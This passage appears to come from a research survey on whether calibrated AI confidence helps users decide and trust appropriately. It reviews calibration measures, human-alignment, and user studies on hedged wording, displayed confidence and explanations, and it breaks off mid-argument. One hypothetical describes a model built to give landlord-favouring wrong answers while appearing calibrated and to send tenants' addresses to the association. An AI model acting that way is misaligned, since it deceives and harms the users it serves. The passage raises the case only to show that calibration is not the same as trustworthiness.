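Having no regret means only that she has used the number as well as possible, and the number may not be very useful. In the example from the first section, six of the ten answers are correct. If checking an answer carries a loss of 1 and an error carries a loss of 3, the threshold is about 0.67.

| Confidence on the ten answers | What a user who believes it does | Errors she relies on | Total cost |
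|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | Accepts all ten | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6 on all ten | Checks all ten | 0 | 10 |
| 0.8 on five, 0.4 on five | Accepts five, checks five | 1 | 8 |

The calibrated constant 0.6 protects her from the overconfident 0.9, but she does no better than if she had ignored the signal and checked everything. The third signal, which is also calibrated, saves her two units. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) likewise notes that more refined rain forecasts let people fit their decisions to their own utilities.

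Choosing models by expected calibration error (ECE) can favour a model that always states the same probability. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who reports the true probability of each event gets a measured ECE of at least 1/3, while one who always says 0.5 gets close to zero. Each true probability occurs only once in the sample, so ECE compares it with a single outcome, which is always 0 or 1.

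Good discrimination doesn't entirely solve the problem, because a score can discriminate well without distinguishing between answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, and a confidence score that depended only on the question's difficulty and ignored the answers. The score had a perfect ECE and an AUC of 0.83. Such a score could help the tenant decide whether to check her lease, but not choose between "two months" and "three months" if the model gave her both on different days.

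Two calibrated forecasters can also disagree about the same case. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that one may put the chance of rain at 60% on a day when another puts it at 30%. Each number is the correct frequency of rain across the days that forecaster groups together. The probability that the tenant's answer is right therefore depends on which other answers one groups it with.

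### Calibrated over which cases?

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, build this into their definition. Let $\Phi$ be a rule that sorts cases into groups. For a confidence $f$ that an answer is correct, their definition becomes

$$f(x)=P(\text{correct}\mid\Phi(x))$$

so the confidence in each case equals the share of correct answers in its group. If all cases form one group, the calibrated forecast is the constant. If every distinguishable case is its own group, calibration requires the best probability that the available information allows. Machine-learning researchers usually group cases by the model's confidence, so ordinary calibration falls somewhere in between.

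Suppose a model marks 100 answers about leases "90%". Of the 80 about residential leases, 76 are right, and of the 20 about commercial leases, 14 are right. That makes 90 out of 100, so the number is calibrated, but a shopkeeper asking about a commercial lease should read it as 70%. The usual corrections can't help her because, as *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) explains, they map each score to a new score, and answers about both kinds of lease start with the same score.

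Gaps like this occur in real systems. One of the models in Brom's audit had an ECE of 0.045 over all its Portuguese test cases and 0.312 on those about dates and times. Small groups inflate ECE, which accounts for part of the gap. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examined eight model families in over 100 languages and found systematic differences in calibration between English and the others. A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. People may well turn to a model most often for questions they find hard, in which case an average over all questions would overstate how well calibrated it is on the questions they ask.

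Calibration can also fail when the questions change. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes calibration as a property of a confidence score together with a distribution of cases. If the distribution includes only cases the model gets wrong, any confidence above zero is too high.

The effects of a change of setting vary. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold for accepting answers on one set of multiple-choice questions and applied it to another. For the Qwen and Gemma models, the threshold was so strict that no answers met it. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), confidence ranked answers to much harder biomedical questions almost at random, which creates the opposite danger of accepting wrong answers. Rescaling can't fix this because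 the scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Training can reduce the problem. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to give calibrated confidence before and after they reason, improved calibration on unfamiliar question sets but did not remove the error.

### What the user knows and the model doesn't

Even a probability calibrated for exactly the right population may not be the best guide for someone who knows more than the model. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 answers about notice periods, and 70 are right. Fifty of the answers concern leases on a standard printed form, and 45 of those are right. The other 50 concern leases with handwritten changes, and only 25 of those are right. A tenant can check which kind of lease she has, but the model can't distinguish them because it receives only the typed question.

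Suppose a check costs $1 and an error costs $5, so the threshold for accepting an answer unchecked is 0.8. Someone who goes by the 0.7 alone checks all 100 answers and spends $100. Someone who also uses what she can see accepts the 50 answers about printed leases, where five errors cost her $25, and checks the other 50, for a total of $75. The theorem still holds, because it covers only people who decide from the number alone. Her extra knowledge makes a difference whenever the threshold is between 0.5 and 0.9. If an error cost $20, the threshold would be 0.95 and she would check both kinds of answer.

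In this example the user knows what her extra information is worth. More often she has only a feeling that an answer is right or wrong, and must combine it with the model's probability. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* whether she can still make the best decisions. They assume that a rational user is monotone, meaning that a rise in her own confidence or the model's never makes her less willing to accept an answer. They prove that in infinitely many situations, every monotone policy is worse than the best possible policy, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the user's confidence is informative.

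The table follows the arrangement in their proof, with numbers added. It shows the share of answers that are right for each combination of the model's number and the user's confidence before she sees it. The six combinations are equally common.

| | Model gives 0.63 | Model gives 0.70 | Model gives 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is unsure | 0.5 | – | – |
| User is fairly sure | 0.5 | 0.9 | – |
| User is very sure | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

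Each column averages to the model's number, so the model is calibrated. The user's feeling is also informative, since the rows average 0.5, 0.7 and 0.77. With a threshold of 0.8, she should accept the three combinations where 90% of answers are right. But when the model gives 0.70, that means accepting if she is fairly sure and checking if she is very sure, which a monotone user won't do. Her best option is to accept only when she is very sure and the model gives 0.90, for a loss of 5.5 per six answers, compared with 4.5 if she accepted all three combinations.

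This proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call their arrangement "very stylized", though one reversal like the one in the middle column is enough to produce such a case. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of monotonicity, because a user with a long record of all six combinations could see the pattern and follow it, even if it felt odd. Few people keep such records, so the result is best read as a limit on what a sensible person is likely to discover.

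### Fitting the number to the user's confidence

Their remedy is a property they call human-alignment. Write $h$ for the user's confidence and $b$ for the model's. The two are perfectly aligned if

$$P(\text{correct}\mid h,b)\le P(\text{correct}\mid h',b')\quad\text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } b\le b'$$

When alignment is perfect, higher confidence from the user or the model never goes with a lower chance of being right, and some monotone policy is optimal. If alignment fails by at most $\alpha$, some monotone policy is still close to optimal. With a penalty of 1 for checking and 5 for an error, that policy loses at most $7\alpha$ per decision compared with the best one.

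A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the model separately at each level of the user's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the table, a very sure user would see 0.9 in place of 0.63 and 0.5 in place of 0.70, and could accept everything above 0.8. Few systems ask the user how sure she is before showing their number, as this method would require.

The 2023 paper tested the idea on existing data from 471 people who did four classification tasks with AI advice. People with advice beat people without it on every task. They beat the AI working alone on only one task, naming the city in a photograph, which also had the best alignment. The four tasks differ in many other ways that might explain this result, and the researchers asked for caution until someone had run a proper experiment.

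Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, had 703 people play a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, then saw an AI's probability and could change the guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI but saw differently biased selections of cards, which changed how well the players' confidence aligned with the AI's. When players first guessed the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

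A fourth group saw the poorly aligned cards, but with the AI's numbers recalibrated to players' confidence. The gain was about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for it was weak in games where the first guess was wrong. This smaller figure seems the better guide to what a developer could achieve, because the 15-point difference came from changing the cards people saw, and a developer can't change what a tenant sees in her lease. The researchers expect a larger gain from finer recalibration or more data.

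Alignment may also make a model easier to learn to use. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that under perfect alignment the best policy is a single cut-off on the model's number for each level of the user's confidence. With three levels and 100 possible numbers, the user has to learn three cut-offs instead of 300 combinations. The user still needs to find out afterwards whether each answer was right, so a doctor who gets laboratory results might learn this way, but a tenant who gives notice every few years won't.

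### The user's own chance of being right

Sometimes a user can't check a source and has to choose between the model's answer and their own. If an error would do the same harm either way, the user is justified in choosing the answer more likely to be right. Someone with a 0.5 chance of being right can therefore accept a model's answer at 0.6, but someone with a 0.95 chance should keep their own answer even when the model's probability is 0.9.

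Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) built a system around this comparison in *Who Should I Trust*. Participants judged from five facts about a person, such as age and occupation, whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. A small preliminary study found that people's stated confidence bore no reliable relation to their accuracy, so the researchers estimated each participant's chance of being right on a given case. They fitted a set of rules to 20 of the participant's judgments, let the participant correct the rules, and applied them to the ten most similar cases with known answers. The estimates correlated moderately with participants' accuracy (0.48). When only the participant or only the AI was right, comparing this estimate with the AI's confidence identified which one in 76% of cases, while trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 0.7 did so in 67%.

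The main experiment, with 289 valid participants, compared three ways of using the estimates. The AI was right on 70% of the cases, and its confidence was calibrated on them.

| What participants received | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and its calibrated confidence | 72.0% |
| AI's answer and both estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| AI's answer, after their own first if they were likelier to be right | 76.7% |
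| AI's explanation, with its answer only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Only the version that changed the order of the answers did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027). The other two versions fell just short of significance (p = 0.078). Participants' self-reported trust in the AI did not differ between the conditions. The experiment gives some support to the idea that calibrated confidence is more useful alongside an estimate of the user's own ability, but the gains are small and come from one task.

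A user who follows whichever is more confident, herself or the model, can do worse than either would alone, even if both are calibrated. Suppose her chance of being right is 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the other half, and she knows which half each question belongs to. The model gives a probability of 0.7 for every answer, but is right 90% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If she follows the higher number, she keeps her own answers on the first half and takes the model's on the second, and is right only 65% of the time. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, that no non-trivial fixed rule for combining calibrated confidences from two predictors can guarantee doing at least as well as the worse predictor.

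Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a system which assigns each case to the person or the model must itself be calibrated finely enough to identify where each does better. The system can't fully meet this requirement if the person relies on information it can't observe, such as the handwritten changes in a lease.

### When a calibrated number warrants trust

Calibration is evidence about correctness, but a user might also trust a model to act in their interest or keep their data private. Suppose a landlords' association designs a model to give tenants the correct notice period nine times in ten and a wrong one that benefits the landlord the tenth time. If the model states 90% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated. It could also send every tenant's address to the association without changing its expected calibration error.

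Calibration can warrant a user's trust that a model's answers are correct. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so if the model gets worse but stays calibrated, its average confidence falls. A user who accepts only answers above a confidence threshold will then usually accept fewer of them, even if she hasn't noticed any errors herself. This requires her to act on the stated confidence, however, and *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes an experiment in which calibration alone was not enough to change people's decisions.

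An update that lowers a model's accuracy may also spoil its calibration, so someone has to test the calibration again. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* notes that relying on stated confidence requires users to trust that it indicates accuracy. Like other extrinsic trust, this trust is only as reliable as the test that supports it.

Bairaktari and colleagues show that no finite sample can confirm the full no-regret guarantee for people who act on exact probabilities. If every prediction in the sample is different, someone who knows the outcomes can always find a rule that would have done better. The researchers solve this by having users round the probabilities before acting on them. Even then, the ordinary binned ECE converges slowly. For a perfectly calibrated model, the error it shows by chance shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so cutting that error to a tenth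 takes a thousand times as many answers. The researchers propose a measure that needs fewer answers. A tester who wants to vouch for a model's calibration on commercial leases or in Portuguese needs a separate sample for each.

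## How users respond to the confidence a model shows

Most chatbot users don't see a calibrated probability they could act on. They read an answer, usually with some explanation, and judge from the text how likely the answer is to be right.

### Readers who see only the text

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people make this judgment. In their two main experiments, 301 American adults each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants saw only text, but the researchers had already extracted the model's internal probabilities for the same answers and could compare them with the participants' estimates. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now old, and newer ones may explain their answers differently.

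With the models' default explanations, the internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The participants' estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference in AUC the discrimination gap, and they call the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) the calibration gap.

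A small calibration gap doesn't always come with a small discrimination gap. For GPT-4o, the participants' ECE was 0.165 and the model's was 0.141, so the participants were only slightly worse calibrated than the model. But GPT-4o had the largest discrimination gap of the three models.

The calibration gap also depends on which questions the researchers picked. They spread the questions evenly over the range of internal probability, so the experiment included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o answered 63% of the experiment's trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. Someone who expected 85% accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident in the model. That expectation can't explain the discrimination gap, which depends only on how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

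In the second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their internal probability. Each more confident wording raised participants' estimates. Participants also gave higher estimates when the text was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and the bare statements of confidence about 9. The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. There was no clear evidence that participants who thought they knew a subject well were better at spotting errors in it.

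Small changes in wording can also affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The figure for "I would answer it's", which expresses no doubt, was 68%, the same as for "I'm fairly sure it's". People seem to treat an answer without a hedge as a fairly confident one. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

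### Matching the words to the internal probability

If wording changes what readers believe, a developer could choose wording that fits the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the estimates from their second experiment where the wording happened to follow a set rule. For GPT-3.5, the rule was "not sure" for internal probabilities up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that.

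| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, internal probability | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, users with default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, users with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, internal probability | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, users with default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, users with matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

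Matching closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2. With GPT-4o, users ended up better calibrated than the internal probabilities, which were somewhat too low on these questions. This was possible because users saw one of three phrases instead of those probabilities and made their own numerical estimates from it.

These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.649 and the ECE 0.203 across all the cut-offs they tried, still better than with default explanations. On the other hand, no participant used a model whose wording followed its internal probability throughout. Someone who did might learn to give the wording more weight.

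Matched wording improved participants' estimates but did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after reading the model's reply, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. They scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52%, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%. When they disagreed with a model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

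Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of independent knowledge, which seems right. A reader who knows that an answer about physics is doubtful can't tell from that alone which other option is correct. Knowing that an answer is doubtful would still help the tenant, who can check her lease.

### A number on the screen

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 participants predict people's income bracket from eight facts about each person, much as in Ma and colleagues' experiment. After each prediction, participants saw some information from an AI, chose between its prediction and their own, and then learned which was right. For half of the participants, the information included a well-calibrated confidence score, phrased as how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people.

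Participants who saw the AI's confidence score switched to its prediction more often, but mainly when the score was above 80%. Those who saw no score switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The same pattern appeared in groups that had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction.

Participants' final decisions were no more accurate, though. On their own, they were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Participants seldom disagreed with the AI when its confidence was high, so they had little to gain from deferring more, and their own predictions were no better than the AI's when its confidence was low.

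A calibrated score can't fix this. Suppose the AI is right in 55 of 100 low-confidence cases, a participant is right in 51, and they disagree in 40. Each case has only two possible answers, so when they disagree, either the AI or the participant is right. The AI is therefore right in 22 of the disagreements and the participant in 18. If she keeps her own answer in all 100 cases, she makes four fewer correct decisions than if she followed the AI. She would gain only if she were right in more than half of the disagreements, and that depends on what information she has that the AI lacks.

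Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to create such an advantage by withholding marital status from the AI in half the groups and telling participants so. This did not significantly change how often participants switched or how accurate they were, but with nine people in each of eight groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In their second experiment, nine more participants saw a chart of how each fact had contributed to the prediction instead of a score. Their switching did not vary with the AI's confidence, though this experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect.

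### Displays that run too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied the confidence an AI displayed while keeping its accuracy at 70%. Participants identified photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco, first alone and then with the AI's advice. The displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each experiment had 126 participants. In the second, the researchers told participants at the start whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks.

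| Average confidence shown | Told about calibration | Switched to the AI's answer | Gain in accuracy (points) | Trust in the AI's predictions (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 6.5 | 4.99 |
| 70% | No | 57% | 11.9 | 5.17 |
| 80% | No | 70% | 7.2 | 5.22 |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 7.0 | 4.42 |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 12.5 | 5.01 |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 8.0 | 4.42 |

In the first experiment, ten points more or less of displayed confidence changed behaviour a great deal, and cost participants roughly 40% of the benefit of the advice. With the overconfident AI, the rate of switching to wrong answers rose from 28% to 41%. With the underconfident one, the rate of not switching to correct answers rose from 73% to 83%. (Those last two figures look alarming, but they probably include correct answers that participants had already given themselves, so only the difference between them matters.)

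However, trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. Only about a quarter of the participants with a miscalibrated AI recognised that it was miscalibrated, and most of the others thought its confidence was appropriate. Participants received no feedback, so they could compare the AI's answers only with their own guesses. A person can therefore trust an overconfident system no more than a calibrated one and still make more mistakes by following it, because she believes the higher confidence it states.

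About three quarters of the warned participants recognised the miscalibration. Those with the overconfident AI followed fewer wrong answers, but they overcorrected. They switched to its answers less often than people with the calibrated AI did, although both systems were right equally often. With the underconfident AI, the warning reduced trust in its predictions and hardly changed how often participants switched, even though learning that an AI is better than its numbers suggest is a reason to follow it more.

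Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill. Participants who trusted the confidence scores more also tended to trust the predictions more (a correlation of 0.65), which fits the idea that doubt about one spread to the other.

The example in the warning may also explain the result. It described an overconfident AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Participants who took the example literally would have discounted the AI too much. The feedback is a less likely cause, because the group with the calibrated AI also received it and their trust hardly changed. The warned and unwarned participants were also in separate experiments, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than the comparisons within each experiment.

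### Calibrating the number, or correcting for the reader

Li and colleagues conclude that better calibration is the basic remedy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested how calibration affects users of two real prediction models. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Everyone worked through 20 cases, learned the outcome of each, and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

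Different groups saw different versions of the probabilities. Some saw the model's raw output and some saw calibrated output. Others saw either of these with a further correction, taken from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The standard formula for the perceived probability is

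$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma=0.71$, a value earlier researchers fitted to Americans, people perceive a stated 90% as 79% and a stated 10% as 17%. The correction reverses this, so if the calibrated probability is 79%, the system displays roughly 90% and the reader perceives 79%.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between these four versions in either experiment and did not change significantly from the first case to the last.

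Participants' decisions did differ, as measured by the correlation between their ratings and the displayed probabilities. Calibration alone left this correlation almost unchanged. Calibration with the prospect-theory correction gave the highest correlation in both experiments, significantly higher than every alternative except the corrected raw output in the loan experiment.

Calibration may still matter to users despite these results. The raw models were already fairly well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans, so calibration had little to correct. A correlation is also unaffected by a constant shift. If every displayed number rose by ten points and people approved more loans as a result, the correlation could stay the same. Li and colleagues measured how often people followed the advice, which a constant shift could change, so the two sets of results are compatible.

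The correction's benefit could also have a more mundane explanation. Pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1 spreads them out, which tends to raise a correlation even if people read the numbers just as they did before. The correction also leaves the display uncalibrated. A user who takes the numbers literally and accepts anything above 85% would accept a prediction shown as "90%" that is right only 79% of the time.

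### After a run of confident mistakes

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave participants a sequence of 60 questions. For each one, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises because some participants in an earlier trial with real ones had looked up the answers.

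One group saw a consistent signal throughout. The others did too, except in questions 11 to 15, where some saw five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and others saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%.

The five confident errors had a lasting effect. Participants afterwards bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the consistent group, and judged 78% of answers correctly instead of 89%. The five underconfident answers lowered bets much less but reduced earnings nearly as much. Participants earned 4.2 cents per question after them, compared with 4.0 after the confident errors and 5.2 in the consistent group.

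In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors. One error lowered bets by half a cent, which was not statistically significant, and three lowered them by 0.8 cents. After five errors, people's judgment recovered, but they did not bet more. They judged 86% of answers correctly up to question 40 and 90% after it, close to the 92% among people who had seen no such errors, while their average bet went from 5.4 cents to 5.3. Part of this caution is reasonable, since nobody told them that the confident errors had ended. The session took under seven minutes on average, so the experiment can't show what happens over weeks.

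Confident errors in one subject also reduced trust in another. When the AI answered both trivia and mathematics questions and made confident errors in only one subject, bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. Similarly, a tenant who catches the model in a confident mistake about deposits might become warier of what it writes about notice periods. That extra caution makes sense only if the same weakness causes errors on both topics.

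Dhuliawala and colleagues call the consistent signal calibrated, but they mean that confidence was high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Right answers had confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%, so every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. The signal is badly calibrated by the usual definition, with an ECE of about 0.27, but it separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.96. Someone who used it optimally would judge about 91% of answers correctly, and participants did about that well. Because they saw the outcome after every question, they learned to use the signal even though its scale was wrong. The confident errors damaged the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, which participants had come to depend on.

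The bets are an imperfect measure of trust. Participants bet on their own judgment, so a person who was sure the AI was wrong would also bet 10 cents. A low bet shows that the participant is unsure what to make of the AI's signal, which isn't quite the same as distrusting the AI.

### Hedges, highlights and labels

A model can also show its confidence in words. Kim and colleagues (2024) studied hedges at the start of a model's reply. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that both trust and reliance are highly sensitive to phrasing. Readers may take the first-person hedge to be about the answer and the impersonal one to be about the topic.

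Vasconcelos and colleagues compared two ways of highlighting parts of AI-written code. Programmers finished faster when the highlights marked the parts they were likely to edit, and they preferred this method. Highlighting tokens with a low internal probability did not help them, probably because a token can have a low probability when several others would work just as well, as with the name of a variable. A programmer who stops to inspect the name wastes her time, whereas highlighting likely edits shows her where the code needs work.

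Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about what they think a confidence label means. Their answers included the probability that the response is correct, the share of it that is accurate, and how far it agrees with the source it cites. Some moved between meanings within a single interview. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but others found them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. Even a perfectly calibrated "85%" would mislead users who read it as the share of a response that is accurate.

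In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI chatbots, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the two least common ways of checking a response. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

The researchers then showed 5,151 people one chatbot conversation each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine, in which the response was either right or wrong. Some responses had no indicator. Others showed high or low confidence as a label, a prominent bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). The rest had source icons, in one version alongside confident or doubtful wording. The indicators had a small effect on people's first impressions, which disappeared once participants learned whether the response was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers regardless of the indicator.

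Some of that disappearance is expected, since a label adds no information about an answer already known to be right or wrong. But the label still gives information about the chatbot. A chatbot that displays 30% beside a wrong answer deserves more trust next time than one that displays 85%, and participants seem to have given this difference little weight. One interviewee had predicted a much stronger reaction to a confident mistake: "I would probably not use AI again." People may overestimate how strongly they would react, or a single mistake may be too few to have much effect, as it was in the betting game.

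### Which studies measured trust

Nearly all of these studies are about trust by their own description, but they recorded different things.

| Study | User's estimate | Trust rating | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Probability that each answer is right | None | Own answers to the multiple-choice questions |
| *Relying on the Unreliable* | None | None | Relying on an answer or not |
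| Zhang, Liao and Bellamy | None | None | Switching to the AI's prediction |
| Li and colleagues | None | In its predictions, its confidence scores and its overall capability | Switching to the AI's answer |
| *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* | None | After every case | Stated likelihood of cancelling or approving |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Right or wrong, for each answer | None | Size of the bet |
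| Warren and colleagues | Accuracy on a five-point scale | Before and after learning the truth | None |

Steyvers and colleagues' results on wording and length concern what people believe about particular answers. Participants had nothing to lose if they were wrong, so the experiments don't show whether a longer explanation would make anyone more willing to risk relying on the model. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy measured trust as reliance, a behaviour, because earlier work suggested that self-reported trust is a poor guide to how people behave.

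In studies that measured both ratings and behaviour, the confidence display could change behaviour without changing ratings, possibly because the two depend on different evidence. A participant can use the number beside an answer to decide whether to accept that answer without forming a new opinion of the system. Her opinion changes when she learns something about the system itself, such as that its confidence is unreliable or that its predictions keep failing.

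Feedback probably explains much of the rest. Participants who learned the outcomes also learned how to interpret the numbers, even when the scale was wrong. Those who didn't had only the display and the text, so they believed the number as shown or judged the answer by the length of its explanation. The tenant is in the same position as this second group, since she may never learn whether "two months" was right unless her landlord objects to the letter.

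One control group in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* comes close to the test of warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, in which an experimenter changes a model's capability and checks whether trust changes with it. This group saw probabilities similar to those in the corrected and calibrated version, but the researchers drew the outcomes at random, so the predictions were worthless. Its participants gave the lowest trust ratings of any group. Since the display was similar and only the capability differed, at least part of the trust in the other groups was warranted. However, this group's predictions had no value at all, and participants saw the outcome of every one.

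## Why explanations and inspectability do not amount to trust

Even if people can examine a model, several separate things have to go right before a user rightly trusts it. Showing readers how the model works is one obvious remedy for the many errors they miss when they judge an answer by its wording or length. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) quotes a US standards agency, a journal editorial and Google's guidance for developers, all of which treat some form of interpretability as necessary or crucial for trust.

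### Four steps from inspectability to trust

Suppose a tenants' association writes a program that calculates notice periods from 40 rules, and publishes the rules on its website. Rule 17 applies a repealed law to leases signed before 2015.

| Step | What it is | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The program is open to inspection | A property of the program | The website runs a newer version with rules that nobody has published |
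| Someone has inspected it | An event | The rules have been online for a year and nobody has read them |
| The user understands the result | Knowledge | A law student reports that rule 17 "misapplies the former Act", and the tenant can't tell whether that concerns her lease |
| The user trusts the program | An attitude | She learns that the mistake doesn't concern her lease, follows the reason, and still can't bring herself to send the letter |

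People can also trust the program without going through any of the first three steps. The tenant's neighbour trusts it because the website looks official. And a tenant whose lease dates from 2012 should trust the program less after going through all four steps than she did before. A rise in trust therefore doesn't show that an inspection worked.

### An explanation that rightly lowered trust

The best-known case for explanations comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They argue that people won't use a model they don't trust, and that their trust depends directly on how well they understand its behaviour. Their method, LIME, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out patches of a photograph, and records what the model predicts for each. It then fits a simple model to those predictions, giving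 more weight to copies that are close to the original:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is a candidate explanation and $x$ is the input. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on the altered copies, $\pi_x$ weights each copy by its closeness to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. If a classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a wolf, and that probability falls to 0.20 with the snow greyed out but only to 0.85 with the animal greyed out, the explanation gives the snow a weight of about 0.70 and the animal about 0.05.

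Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier of this sort. They trained it on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without it. After seeing only the predictions, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

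All four steps worked for most of these students, who ended up distrusting the classifier. Three still trusted it. Only two students failed to mention snow, so at least one of those three had noticed the snow and trusted the classifier anyway.

The experiment included no good classifier, so it didn't test whether explanations lower trust only in bad ones. The students also knew what a spurious correlation was, which most users don't, and the flaw was easier to see than most.

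### Shen's argument that behaviour is enough

Shen holds that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that the ability to run a model at will is both. He adopts the idea that a user trusts a model to keep a particular contract, and argues as follows:

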